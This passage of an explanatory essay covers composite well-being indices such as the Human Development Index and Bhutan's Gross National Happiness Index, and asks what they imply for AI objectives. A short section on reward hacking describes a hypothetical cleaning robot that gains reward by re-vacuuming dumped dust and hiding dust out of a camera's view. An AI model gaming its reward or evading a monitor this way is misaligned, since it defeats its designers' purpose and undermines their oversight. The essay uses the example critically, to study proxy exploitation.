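# Composite Well-Being Indices in Public Policy and What They Suggest for AI Objectives

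## Measuring well-being with several indicators

Governments, international bodies and research groups compute composite well-being indices, which combine several measures of how people live, such as income, health and schooling, into a single number. The best-known example, the Human Development Index, dates from 1990. Its creators, and the many who followed them, wanted to replace or at least supplement gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have proposed using sets of well-being measures to score AI systems or to define the goals those systems pursue. These proposals concern human welfare; whether AI systems could have welfare of their own is a separate debate.

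### What GDP leaves out

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* cites this warning and adds that GDP is still the number governments watch most closely.

People have treated GDP as a measure of welfare because higher GDP per head means that people can buy more, and they presumably buy what does them most good. In *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) explain that this inference holds only if growth raises everyone's income, income can buy everything that matters to the quality of a life, and growth does no serious damage along the way. All three assumptions are doubtful. Leisure, friendship and unpaid care have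 no market price, so GDP mostly omits them. GDP per head is an average, so it rises by the same amount whether the gains go to a few people or to everyone. Longer working hours add to GDP but leave people less time for their families.

Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), both former heads of government, point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP goes up when a forest is felled or an oil spill is cleaned up, but not when a parent looks after a child.

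Critics can overstate the case against GDP. Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues in Hear This Idea's *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy* that economists have used consumption data less naively than their critics suppose. People also set their own priorities when they spend money, which surveys don't always let them do. GDP has practical advantages too, because countries compile it by common rules and international institutions have built their models around it. That is probably why most reformers ask to supplement GDP rather than abolish it.

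### From social indicators to dashboards

In Alexandrova's rough chronology, development scholars of the mid and late twentieth century turned to social indicators such as child mortality and access to education to track how countries emerging from colonial rule were faring. The capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum grew out of this work. It treats well-being as something like the freedom to achieve human ends such as being nourished, traveling, getting an education and marrying. That approach inspired the Human Development Index, which covers income, health and education. Psychologists took up the subject in the 1980s and 1990s with surveys that asked people about their moods or their satisfaction with their lives as a whole.

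The 2008 financial crisis intensified the debate. According to Eurofound's *Launch of Stiglitz report on economic performance and social progress* (2010), President Nicolas Sarkozy of France, who thought the classical indicators insufficient, had commissioned a group of experts led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz to propose new ones, and the group submitted its report on 14 September 2009. It is usually called the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report, after Stiglitz, Sen and the French economist Jean-Paul Fitoussi. The report mainly recommended that official statistics shift their emphasis from economic production to people's well-being. It also favoured showing many measures side by side over combining them into one number.

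The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed in 2011 with its Better Life Initiative, which includes an index whose weights the public can set. Bhutan has a Gross National Happiness Index, and New Zealand's government presented a "wellbeing budget" in 2019.

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a panel to recommend a limited set of indicators that would "complement and go beyond" GDP, which led to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026). The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP* reports that the panel proposed 31 indicators covering current well-being, inequality and the stocks of physical, natural and social capital on which future well-being depends. Governments have not yet decided what to do with the proposal. According to the United Nations, member states were still discussing the scope of the negotiations in late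 June 2026. Some countries already use similar sets of indicators. Britain publishes 59 measures of national well-being each year and updates seven headline ones every quarter, as the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) explains.

### How an index turns measurements into a ranking

An indicator is a single measured quantity, such as life expectancy at birth. A dimension is an aspect of well-being, such as health, that one or more indicators represent. The distinction matters because statisticians cannot directly measure the dimensions people care about.

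Two invented countries, Arvel and Brenna, differ on two dimensions, health and education. Life expectancy represents health, and adults' average years of schooling represent education. Arvel has a life expectancy of 82 years and an average of 8 years of schooling, while Brenna's figures are 70 and 12.

Nobody can sensibly add years of life to years of school, so the maker of an index first rescales both to run from 0 to 1. This step is normalisation, and the usual method needs a fixed minimum and maximum for each indicator, which statisticians call goalposts:

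normalised value = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

Suppose the goalposts are 50 and 90 years for life expectancy, and 0 and 16 years for schooling. Arvel then gets (82 − 50) ÷ 40 = 0.80 for health and 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 for education. Brenna gets 0.50 for health and 0.75 for education.

Designers then choose weights, which set how much each indicator counts, and an aggregation rule, the formula that combines the normalised values into a composite index. The simplest rule, the weighted arithmetic mean, multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results.

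| | Health (0–1) | Education (0–1) | Index, weights 50/50 | Index, weights 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvel | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.650** | 0.620 |
| Brenna | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | **0.650** |

With equal weights, Arvel ranks first. Moving a tenth of the total weight from health to education puts Brenna first, although nobody's life in either country has changed. The ranking changes when the weight on health falls below about 45 per cent. No measurement can establish whether that weight should be 44 or 46 per cent, because it expresses a judgement about what matters.

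The choice of goalposts can have the same effect, though it looks far more technical. If the weights stay equal but the maximum for schooling is 12 years instead of 16, perhaps because 12 years completes secondary school, Arvel's education value becomes 0.67 and Brenna's becomes 1. Brenna then moves ahead, 0.750 to 0.733.

Both flips come from the trade-off rate, which is how much of one indicator it takes to offset the loss of a unit of another. With equal weights and the original goalposts, an extra year of schooling raises the index as much as two and a half extra years of life. With weights of 40 and 60, it raises the index as much as three and three-quarters extra years of life. Few people who chose 40 and 60 because they sounded reasonable would have proposed that second rate directly.

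Burger and colleagues repeat a standard list of complaints against composite indices, including the discretion involved in choosing components and weights. Another is that a weighted arithmetic mean assumes a gain in one dimension can make up for any loss in another. A less obvious complaint is that the index cannot capture whether the same people hold several advantages. If half the people in a country were rich and unschooled and the other half poor and educated, an index computed from national averages would give it the same value as a country where half the people had both money and schooling and the other half had neither.

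A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them. In the example, it would show that people live longer in Arvel and study longer in Brenna. Because it gives no overall verdict, a minister can point to whichever indicator happens to be improving. To address this weakness, Burger and colleagues would put one measure, people's satisfaction with their own lives, at the head of every dashboard. Alexandrova gives a good reason to think this headline measure would not be neutral. Life satisfaction sums up how well people think they are doing, but not what they think matters, and some communities may care about justice or equality in ways that never appear in a satisfaction score.

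### Goodhart's law

Any of these measures may describe well-being adequately but fail once someone uses it as a target. This failure is known as Goodhart's law, a term that came out of British monetary policy.

In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that after he joined the Bank of England in 1968, it asked him to find out whether the demand for money, the amount people and firms choose to hold at given incomes and interest rates, was predictable. If it was, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending. A study published in 1970 found a quite stable relationship between money demand, incomes and interest rates. In 1971 the authorities lifted the limits. Their preferred measure of monetary conditions was £M3, or broad money, which includes deposits that pay interest.

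Within a couple of years the equation had broken down. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the new regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest. At the height of this competition, some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money straight back into a bank deposit. Doing so increased £M3 without financing any purchase or investment.

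Similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the one that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He put this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that any statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the original wording. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase.

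Two details of the episode matter for indices with many indicators. First, the measure lost its meaning because banks competed for business, as the reform had encouraged them to, and this required no cheating. Second, the equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, stayed stable throughout. A second indicator would certainly have helped warn the Bank of the problem. But the Bank was not relying on M1 as its main gauge at the time, so the episode doesn't show whether M1 would have stayed stable if the Bank had based policy on both measures.

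### Reward functions and reward hacking

The designer of an AI system often has to pick a number deliberately and optimize it hard, as the Bank did half by accident. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training, the designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that takes a situation and an action and returns a number. Training then adjusts the system over many trials to increase the total of those numbers. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the rule has no influence on the result.

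Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean floor and rewards the robot for every gram of dust it picks up. A robot that empties its bag onto the carpet and vacuums the same dust again will collect more reward than one that cleans the room once and stops. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means obtaining a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Grams of dust were a proxy, a measurable quantity that the owner used in place of a clean floor. Policy analysts call similar behavior by a hospital or a school gaming. Proxy exploitation covers both, and means raising a proxy while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

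The natural fix is to add a second measure, so the owner mounts a camera on the ceiling and deducts reward whenever dust is visible on the floor. The robot can no longer gain reward by emptying its bag in the middle of the carpet, but it still can by emptying it behind the sofa, out of the camera's view.

### Why an AI designer might look to well-being indices

A designer who wants an AI system to promote human welfare, or at least wants to score how far it does so, has to define welfare in a form that a machine can compute. Statistical offices and international bodies have been attempting much the same thing in public for decades. They have had to choose indicators and defend the weights, and outsiders have published criticisms of the results. An AI designer who doesn't draw on this work is likely to meet the same objections later, when they are harder to address.

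The second attraction of these measures is that they combine several indicators. A plural-indicator objective, which a designer builds for an AI system from several indicators of welfare instead of one, is meant to be harder to exploit, because a trick that inflates one indicator should leave the others unchanged or make them worse. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed a related hope about economic statistics when he presented the expert panel's report in May 2026. In remarks printed in the Daily Tribune as *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), he said that AI should not be judged by its effect on GDP alone, and asked for metrics that match actual goals instead of "proxy measures". However, the indicators on a dashboard are also proxies, so a dashboard only replaces one proxy with several.

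The example of Arvel shows why the hope needs testing. Suppose its government adds four years to the schooling figure by keeping pupils enrolled in classrooms where nobody teaches. This would raise the country's value by 0.25 on an index of schooling alone and by 0.125 on the equally weighted index of health and schooling. Adding the second indicator halves the gain from this manipulation but does not eliminate it.

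An AI system could optimise such an index much harder than any ministry, and it would act on the index's trade-off rates. Most reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, so a designer who starts with a dashboard of welfare indicators usually ends up with a weighted composite index. Publishing an index in which one year of schooling offsets two and a half years of life may do little harm, but a system that maximises that index has a reason to sacrifice years of life for schooling wherever schooling is easier to supply. It is therefore an open question whether using several indicators makes an objective harder to exploit, and under which aggregation rules. The policy record and AI experiments both offer some evidence.

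## Combining indicators into one number: the Human Development Index

The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which still publishes it. Amartya Sen, who helped him design it, had doubts about reducing so much to one crude number. By Sen's later account, Haq persuaded him that only another single number could draw attention away from gross national product. The index has done well at this. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to India's prime minister, considers only GDP more widely used as an indicator of economic progress (Mukherjee, 2026, *India breaks into high human development league for the first time*).

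The index has three dimensions (health, education and standard of living) and four indicators. Life expectancy at birth represents health. Education has two indicators: mean years of schooling, the average that adults aged 25 and over have completed, and expected years of schooling, the number a child starting school now would complete if current enrolment rates lasted. Gross national income (GNI) per head represents the standard of living. GNI is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. UNDP converts it to dollars at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries.

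### Goalposts, logarithms and caps

The calculation begins with the same normalisation that put Arvel and Brenna on a common scale. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these goalposts:

| What is measured | Level that scores 0 | Level that scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected schooling | 0 years | 18 years |
| Mean schooling | 0 years | 15 years |
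| GNI per head, in 2021 dollars at purchasing power parity | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP has a reason for each figure. The minimum life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. Both schooling minimums are zero because societies can get by without formal education. The maximum for expected schooling is 18 years, roughly what a master's degree takes in most countries, and the maximum for mean schooling is 15 years, the highest level projected for 2025. The income minimum is very low because official statistics miss much of what people in the poorest economies grow or make for themselves. These reasons are sensible, but they are about history and data. The goalposts also help determine how many dollars make up for a year of life in the index, and none of the reasons addresses what that amount should be.

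Income gets special treatment. UNDP takes the natural logarithm of a country's income and of both income goalposts before normalising:

income index = (ln Y − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

A logarithm turns equal percentage increases into equal steps. Doubling income adds about 0.105 to the income index, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. An extra $1,000 per head would raise Burundi's income index by 0.117 and Germany's by 0.002. UNDP justifies the logarithm by treating income as a stand-in for capabilities in Sen's sense, since each extra dollar probably expands those capabilities by less than the one before.

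The maximums also work as caps. A country that exceeds one gets a value of 1 for that indicator, so Hong Kong's life expectancy of 85.5 years counts as 85.

UNDP then averages the two normalised schooling values with an ordinary arithmetic mean, so within education a shortfall in one indicator can be fully offset by the other. It defends this on the ground that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are working hard to get every child into school. Between the three dimensions the rule is different. UNDP multiplies their values together and takes the cube root, which gives the geometric mean:

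HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

### Türkiye, worked through

Türkiye ranks 51st in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components*, the table of 2023 data that accompanied the 2025 report. Its four indicators go through the formula like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health: life expectancy of 77.2 years | (77.2 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20) | 0.880 |
| Expected schooling of 19.8 years, counted as 18 | 18 ÷ 18 | 1.000 |
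| Mean schooling of 9.0 years | 9 ÷ 15 | 0.600 |
| Education | (1.000 + 0.600) ÷ 2 | 0.800 |
| Income of $34,507 | ln(345.07) ÷ ln(750) = 5.844 ÷ 6.620 | 0.883 |
| HDI | (0.880 × 0.800 × 0.883)^(1/3) | **0.853** |

This is the published value. Without the cap on expected schooling, all 19.8 years would count and the result would be 0.871. With the cap, another year of expected schooling would not change Türkiye's index, while another year of mean schooling would raise its education value from 0.800 to 0.833. Mean schooling takes much longer to raise, because people who left school decades ago stay in the average for the rest of their lives.

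UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), released on 1 December, seems to keep this method for calculating the HDI. It adds a Nature Relationship Index, but as a separate measure rather than a fourth dimension of the HDI. UNDP's announcement mentions no new formula, and India's reported figures allow a rough check. Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026) lists a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With the 2025 goalposts, these figures give an HDI of 0.699. UNDP published 0.700, and rounding explains the difference.

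The match is less close for Sri Lanka. With the inputs from a Tamil-language Battinews report (2026) on the country's 91st place in the ranking, the formula gives 0.781, while the published value is 0.779. Rounding can only just explain the difference. The formula is therefore probably unchanged, but two countries are too few to rule out a small adjustment to a goalpost.

Outlook India notes that UNDP recalculates the whole historical series with every report, and that India's value for 2023 went from 0.685 in the 2025 report to 0.692 in the 2026 one. Comparing the headline values of two successive reports therefore mixes real progress with revisions.

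### Brunei and the income that no longer counts

Brunei's income per head in 2023 was $75,827, which is $827 above the cap, so its income value is 1. Its health value is 0.851 and its education value is 0.691. The geometric mean of the three is 0.838, which differs from the published 0.837 because the inputs are rounded. Brunei ranked ninth in the world for income and joint 60th for human development.

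UNDP set the maximum for income at $75,000 per person so that income beyond it would not directly raise a country's HDI value or rank. A cap used this way is a sufficiency threshold, a level above which further gains in an indicator no longer count. Nine countries exceeded it in 2023, from Brunei to Liechtenstein at $166,812. All nine have the same income value in the index, so doubling Brunei's income would not directly change its HDI.

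UNDP has changed the threshold considerably. The original 1990 index stopped counting income at just under $5,000, the average official poverty line in a group of industrial countries, because UNDP thought the index should record escape from poverty and not affluence. By the 2000s the cap was $40,000. In 2010 UNDP used the highest income any country had recorded since 1980, about $108,000, so for a few years no country was above the maximum. UNDP adopted the $75,000 figure in 2014.

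The cap matters more to Brunei than to most countries because, according to Zakaria Zoundi of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, the country has committed to measuring its quality of life with reference to the HDI and aims to be among the world's top ten nations by 2035. In the 2023 data, tenth place required an HDI of 0.951. More oil revenue could not get Brunei there unless it led to better health or more schooling. Brunei could reach 0.951 with, for example, a life expectancy of 80.3 years (five more than now), 18 expected years of schooling (up from 13.7) and 12.8 mean years of schooling (up from 9.3).

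The cap offers some defence against gaming. Brunei cannot raise its HDI by inflating its income statistics or by giving up health for growth. But the index also misses losses above the cap, so the cap protects it only if the designer is right that nothing important happens above that level. Qatar, with an income of $105,353 a head, could lose $30,000 of it, more than a quarter, without any change in its HDI.

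### From an arithmetic to a geometric mean

Until 2009 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions. Critics had long objected that this allowed a gain in one dimension to fully offset a loss in another, however bad the other had become. UNDP switched to the geometric mean in its twentieth-anniversary report in 2010. It also replaced adult literacy and school enrolment with the two schooling indicators used now, and GDP with GNI.

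Brenna, the invented country with a health value of 0.50 and an education value of 0.75, illustrates the effect of the switch. Suppose its life expectancy falls from 70 to 62 years while its average schooling rises from 12 to 15.2 years. Its health value drops to 0.30 and its education value rises to 0.95. The arithmetic mean stays at 0.625, but the geometric mean falls from 0.612 to 0.534. More schooling cannot make up for this fall, because the education value would have to reach 1.25 and the scale ends at 1.

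Smaller losses can still be offset. If Brenna's life expectancy fell by two years, to 68, it would take 12.8 years of schooling to make up for the loss under an arithmetic mean and 13.3 under a geometric mean. The 2010 change therefore limited substitution between dimensions, although people sometimes describe it as ending substitution altogether. As the weaker dimension deteriorates, the geometric mean requires larger gains elsewhere to compensate, and past some point no gain is enough.

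Using a geometric mean matters most for countries with uneven results. Türkiye's three values are so close together that an arithmetic mean would give 0.854 instead of 0.853. Djibouti's income is $6,368 per head, nearly four times Malawi's $1,634, and its life expectancy is only slightly lower, but a child starting school there can expect 6.2 years of education, compared with 9.9 in Malawi. An arithmetic mean of the 2023 values would put Djibouti ahead, 0.547 to 0.533, but the published index puts Malawi ahead, 0.517 to 0.513. Anyone who thinks higher income should not make up for a failure to educate children will probably prefer the published order.

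The change of mean addresses imbalance between dimensions but not inequality between people, so UNDP also computes an Inequality-adjusted HDI. This version reduces each dimension's value by a percentage that depends on the inequality in that dimension, then takes the geometric mean of the reduced values. The percentage is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean across the population, a measure that the British economist Anthony Atkinson devised. Mukherjee gives India's losses as 15.1 per cent for life expectancy, 36.9 per cent for education and 36.1 per cent for income, which together lower its index from 0.700 to 0.490. UNDP acknowledges that this version does not capture whether the same people are deprived in several dimensions at once, because that would require a single survey covering all three, which many countries lack.

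### What a year of life trades for

Every composite index implies a trade-off rate between any two of its indicators, even if its designer never calculated it. The most uncomfortable one in the HDI is how much extra income per head would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year.

Hold schooling fixed. The HDI then stays the same whenever the product of the health and income values stays the same. The health value is proportional to L − 20, where L is life expectancy, and the income value is proportional to ln(Y/Ymin), where Y is income per head and Ymin is the income minimum. So the quantity to keep constant is

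(L − 20) × ln(Y/Ymin)

A small change dL in life expectancy alters this by ln(Y/Ymin) × dL. A small change dY in income alters it by (L − 20) × dY/Y. Setting the sum of the two to zero and solving for the income that offsets a small loss of life gives

trade-off rate = Y × ln(Y/Ymin) ÷ (L − 20)

As long as the country is below the caps, the rate depends on the minimums but not on the schooling value or either maximum. For Türkiye the rate is 34,507 × 5.844 ÷ 57.2, or about $3,525 for a year of life. Because the rate is a slope, it holds exactly only for small changes, and making up for the loss of one whole year would take about $3,780.

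GNI is income per year, while life expectancy describes a whole lifetime, so the index treats one year of life as equal to $3,525 in every year that a person lives. Over 77 years that is about $270,000, or nearly eight times Türkiye's annual income per head, which makes the figure look much less outrageous than it does at first.

The rate also depends on where UNDP happened to set the goalposts. If UNDP had set the life expectancy minimum at 40 years instead of 20, Türkiye's rate would be about $5,420. UNDP chose 20 because of historical evidence about twentieth-century mortality, but that choice also helps determine how much the index values longevity today.

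One more year of mean schooling would also raise Türkiye's index about as much as $8,400 of extra income or 2.4 extra years of life. Few Turkish voters would probably choose that exchange if asked directly.

### Ravallion's critique

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, calculated these rates for the new index in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). He obtained $0.51 for an extra year of life in Zimbabwe and about $8,800 in Qatar.

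Both follow from the formula above with that year's goalposts, which included an income minimum of $163. The 2010 report listed Qatar's income as $79,426 and its life expectancy as 76 years, so its rate was 79,426 × ln(79,426/163) ÷ 56, or just under $8,800. Zimbabwe, after years of economic collapse and hyperinflation, had a recorded income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47. Its rate was 176 × ln(176/163) ÷ 27, or $0.50 with these rounded inputs.

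A gap between the two countries was to be expected, since a dollar does far more for someone who has little. The old arithmetic mean had one too. Its trade-off rate was

Y × ln(Ymax/Ymin) ÷ (Lmax − Lmin)

Only Y in this expression varies from country to country, so a year of life was worth the same share of income everywhere, about a tenth. With the same goalposts in both versions, the switch to a geometric mean multiplied each country's rate by its income value divided by its health value. The rate stayed almost the same in countries where the two values are about equal, like Türkiye. Zimbabwe in 2010 had a health value of 0.43 and an income value of 0.012, so its rate fell by a factor of about 36.

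| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Rate with arithmetic mean | Rate with geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2010 report | $176 | 47.0 | $18 | $0.50 |
| Qatar, 2010 report | $79,426 | 76.0 | $8,170 | $8,780 |
| South Sudan, 2023 data | $688 | 57.6 | $70 | $35 |
| Zimbabwe, 2023 data | $3,511 | 62.8 | $358 | $292 |
| Türkiye, 2023 data | $34,507 | 77.2 | $3,510 | $3,530 |
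| United States, 2023 data | $73,650 | 79.3 | $7,500 | $8,200 |

The problem arises because a geometric mean responds to proportional changes, and a small absolute improvement in a value near zero is a large proportional one. Another $13 of income per person would nearly have doubled Zimbabwe's income value in 2010. To raise the index by the same amount through health alone, the country would have had to increase life expectancy from 47 to about 72 years. When income is at the index's minimum, the extra income needed to offset a lost year of life expectancy falls to zero, so a tiny gain in income could offset almost any loss of life expectancy.

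This result is awkward for UNDP's reform, which adopted the geometric mean to stop countries from neglecting their worst dimension. It does this by making gains in that dimension count for more. In Zimbabwe the worst dimension was income, and income gains counted for so much that longevity was nearly worthless by comparison. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could raise its HDI with quite modest economic growth.

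His second complaint was that the new index valued an extra year of school at many times what schooling adds to people's earnings. The 2023 figures for Türkiye still fit the pattern. A year of mean schooling is equivalent in the index to 24 per cent of income, whereas labour economists usually estimate that a year of school raises earnings by around a tenth. This objection is weaker than the one about longevity, because Sen and Haq wanted education in the index partly for its own sake, and so one would expect its value to exceed the market return. That reasoning doesn't settle how large the difference should be, and no one at UNDP seems to have chosen the number deliberately.

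The extremes have become much milder since 2010. In the 2023 data, South Sudan has the lowest rate, at about $35, or 5 per cent of its income per head. The United States has the highest of any country below the income cap, at about $8,200, or 11 per cent. In 2010 the corresponding shares were 0.3 per cent for Zimbabwe and 11 per cent for Qatar. The logarithm accounts for most of the remaining dollar gap between rich and poor countries, and the geometric mean roughly doubles it.

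The improvement comes partly from the data, since no country now has a recorded income anywhere near the minimum, and partly from a change to the minimum itself. In 2010 UNDP set the minimum at the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008. In 2011 it lowered the minimum to $100. This seemingly minor revision would by itself have raised the implied value of a year of life in Zimbabwe sevenfold, from $0.50 to about $3.70.

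Above the income cap, the formula for the rate no longer applies. Qatar's $8,800 has no present-day equivalent, because no amount of extra income could offset a lost year of life expectancy in its score. But Qatar could now give up about $37,800 per person in exchange for one more year of life expectancy and keep the same score.

### Whether the index puts a price on lives

Jeni Klugman, who directed UNDP's Human Development Report Office, and her colleagues Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi rejected this criticism in *The HDI 2010* (2011). They replied that the index is meant to describe how far countries have expanded people's capabilities, not to price lives, and that it includes income as a proxy for capabilities other than health and education. On this view, deriving a dollar value of life from the formula mistakes a measure of capabilities for a measure of economic welfare, or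 for a guide to what people would pay for longer lives.

This defense has some merit. Nobody at UNDP decided that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth fifty cents or proposed a policy on that basis. A defender can add that low dollar figures in poor countries follow from the humane assumption that a dollar matters more to the poor. But that assumption explains only the fall from $8,170 in Qatar to $18 in Zimbabwe under the arithmetic mean. It does not justify the further fall to $0.50, which came from the geometric mean and the position of the floor.

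Ravallion replied in the *Journal of Economic Inequality* the same year that the formula contains trade-offs regardless of what its makers say it measures. If the index goes up when income rises and life expectancy falls, the gain in income has counted for more than the loss in life expectancy. He accepted that every index needs value judgements, but objected that most users had no idea which ones this index contained, and he wanted UNDP to state the trade-offs openly.

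The strength of the office's defence depends on how people use the index. The implied rates matter little while the index is only a league table that journalists write about once a year. But once a government sets out to climb the table, as Brunei has, the rates determine how much of one kind of progress its officials can trade for another without lowering the country's score, even if the office disclaims those rates.

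Ravallion also offered a replacement, a form of index that the economist Satya Chakravarty had proposed in *A Generalized Human Development Index* (2003). It raises each normalised value to a power r between 0 and 1 and then takes an ordinary arithmetic mean:

index = (health^r + education^r + income^r) ÷ 3

With r at one half, each value enters as its square root. Gains at the bottom of a scale count for more than gains at the top, so the index still favours balance, and a loss becomes harder to offset as it deepens. But the values are no longer multiplied together, so a value close to zero in one dimension doesn't reduce the contribution of the others, and a year of life adds the same amount to the index whether the country is rich or destitute.

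The effect on Zimbabwe's rate depends on whether the index still takes the logarithm of income. If it does, the 2010 figures with r at one half give about $3 for a year of life, six times the official index's rate but still very little. A designer could reasonably drop the logarithm, because the square root already makes extra income count for progressively less. Without the logarithm, Zimbabwe's rate rises to about $29, a sixth of its income, and Qatar's falls to about $1,560, or 2 per cent of its income. Qatar's rate is then just over fifty times Zimbabwe's, a far smaller gap than before.

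### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

Eduardo Zambrano, an economist at California Polytechnic State University, complicated Ravallion's case by examining the rankings as well. In *The "Troubling Tradeoffs" Paradox and a Resolution* (2017), he pointed out that indices with more acceptable trade-offs tend to rank countries in less acceptable ways. Few people would defend the HDI's trade-off rates, yet its ranking looks closer to what people mean by human development than the rankings produced by alternatives with more acceptable rates.

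A square-root index without the logarithm, calculated from 2023 data with the present goalposts and caps, shows how this can happen. It improves on the HDI at the poor end, where South Sudan's rate for a year of life rises from $35 to about $134. But it also makes income differences among rich countries large again. New Zealand has an HDI of 0.938 and Qatar 0.886. On the square-root index Qatar leads by 0.944 to 0.912, although people in the two countries live about equally long and New Zealanders have considerably more schooling. Qatar leads because of its income, and Haq created the HDI to stop income from deciding such comparisons.

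Restoring the logarithm puts Qatar back behind New Zealand, but it also returns Zimbabwe's 2010 rate to $3. In this family of indices, the same feature that keeps income from dominating the ranking of rich countries also puts such a low dollar value on life near the income floor. Other functions might do better on both counts, but finding one would still require somebody to decide which rates and rankings are acceptable, and people who agree on one may well disagree on the other.

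The two sides of this dispute were in effect testing different properties of the index. A ranking depends on each country's level on the index, while an incentive depends on the index's slope, or how much it moves when a country changes something. A formula can have sensible levels and absurd slopes, so statisticians who want only to compare countries can reasonably judge the HDI by its ranking and tolerate the fifty-cent figure. A ministry with a target to meet responds to the slope, and so would an AI system trained to maximise such an index.

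## Counting who has enough: Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness (GNH) Index starts with individuals, whereas UNDP computes the HDI from national averages. Interviewers question thousands of people, and analysts check each person's answers against a list of minimum levels and count how many people meet most of them. The index has kept the same structure since 2010.

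Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced the phrase "Gross National Happiness" in the 1970s as the goal of development, before the index existed. The 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for pursuing it. As Ura, Alkire and colleagues (2012) explain in *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, "happiness" here refers less to mood than to conditions in which people can pursue well-being sustainably, and it includes concern for other people and for nature.

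### Nine domains and 33 indicators

The index has nine dimensions, which its designers call domains. Each counts for a ninth of the total.

| Domain | Indicators, with their share of the domain's weight |
|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction 33%, spirituality 33%, positive emotions 17%, negative emotions 17% |
| Health | Healthy days 30%, disability 30%, mental health 30%, self-rated health 10% |
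| Time use | Working hours 50%, sleep 50% |
| Education | Literacy 30%, schooling 30%, knowledge 20%, values 20% |
| Culture | Artisan skills 30%, cultural participation 30%, native language 20%, traditional etiquette 20% |
| Governance | Political participation 40%, services 40%, government performance 10%, fundamental rights 10% |
| Community | Donations of time and money 30%, safety 30%, community relationships 20%, family 20% |
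| Ecology | Wildlife damage 40%, urban problems 40%, environmental responsibility 10%, pollution and similar problems 10% |
| Living standards | Income 33%, assets 33%, housing 33% |

The designers' 2010 questionnaire covered over 750 variables and took about three hours to answer. They dropped questions that people had misunderstood or often left blank, or that applied only to some people, such as smokers. They also dropped questions asking for opinions about Bhutan's institutions or trends, because the answers might reveal little about the respondent's own life. This left about 175 candidates for the index.

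The index's designers built 13 trial versions with between 15 and 173 indicators, some using only objective indicators and others only subjective ones. They also consulted officials and villagers. The final version has 33 indicators, which draw on 124 survey variables, as a compromise between broad coverage and being easy for the public to follow.

Weights inside a domain depend largely on how far the designers trusted the answers. Outside psychological well-being, each opinion-based indicator gets 10 per cent of its domain's weight. Ura and colleagues worried that people's standards would change as roads, electricity and literacy spread, so lower ratings might reflect higher expectations rather than worse conditions. Six other indicators get 20 per cent each because people might interpret the questions differently or answer less candidly. For example, interviewers asked about family life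 out of relatives' earshot, but respondents might still have worried that someone was listening. Indicators based on more factual questions, such as how many healthy days a person had last month, mostly get 30 per cent or more.

Psychological well-being is made up of feelings and beliefs, but it gets a ninth of the index's weight because the designers considered it integral to GNH. Subjective indicators account for about 17 per cent of the total weight. The line between subjective and objective indicators is blurry, since the "objective" figures for income and sleep also come from what people tell an interviewer.

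The light weights mattered between 2010 and 2015, when the share of people who rated the government's performance highly enough fell from 79.5 to 33.7 per cent. Because this indicator carries only 1.1 per cent of the total weight, the drop lowered people's average score by about half a point, and the index still rose. The designers' caution prevented a false alarm if people had merely come to expect more, but it hid most of the decline if the government had really got worse.

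### The Alkire-Foster method, step by step

Sabina Alkire, one of the index's designers, developed the underlying method with the economist James Foster to measure poverty. Their method counts how many deprivations each person has at the same time. For GNH the designers kept the arithmetic and set the bar higher, at sufficiency instead of poverty:

1. Compare each person with the sufficiency threshold for each of the 33 indicators, and record 1 if the person meets it and 0 if not.
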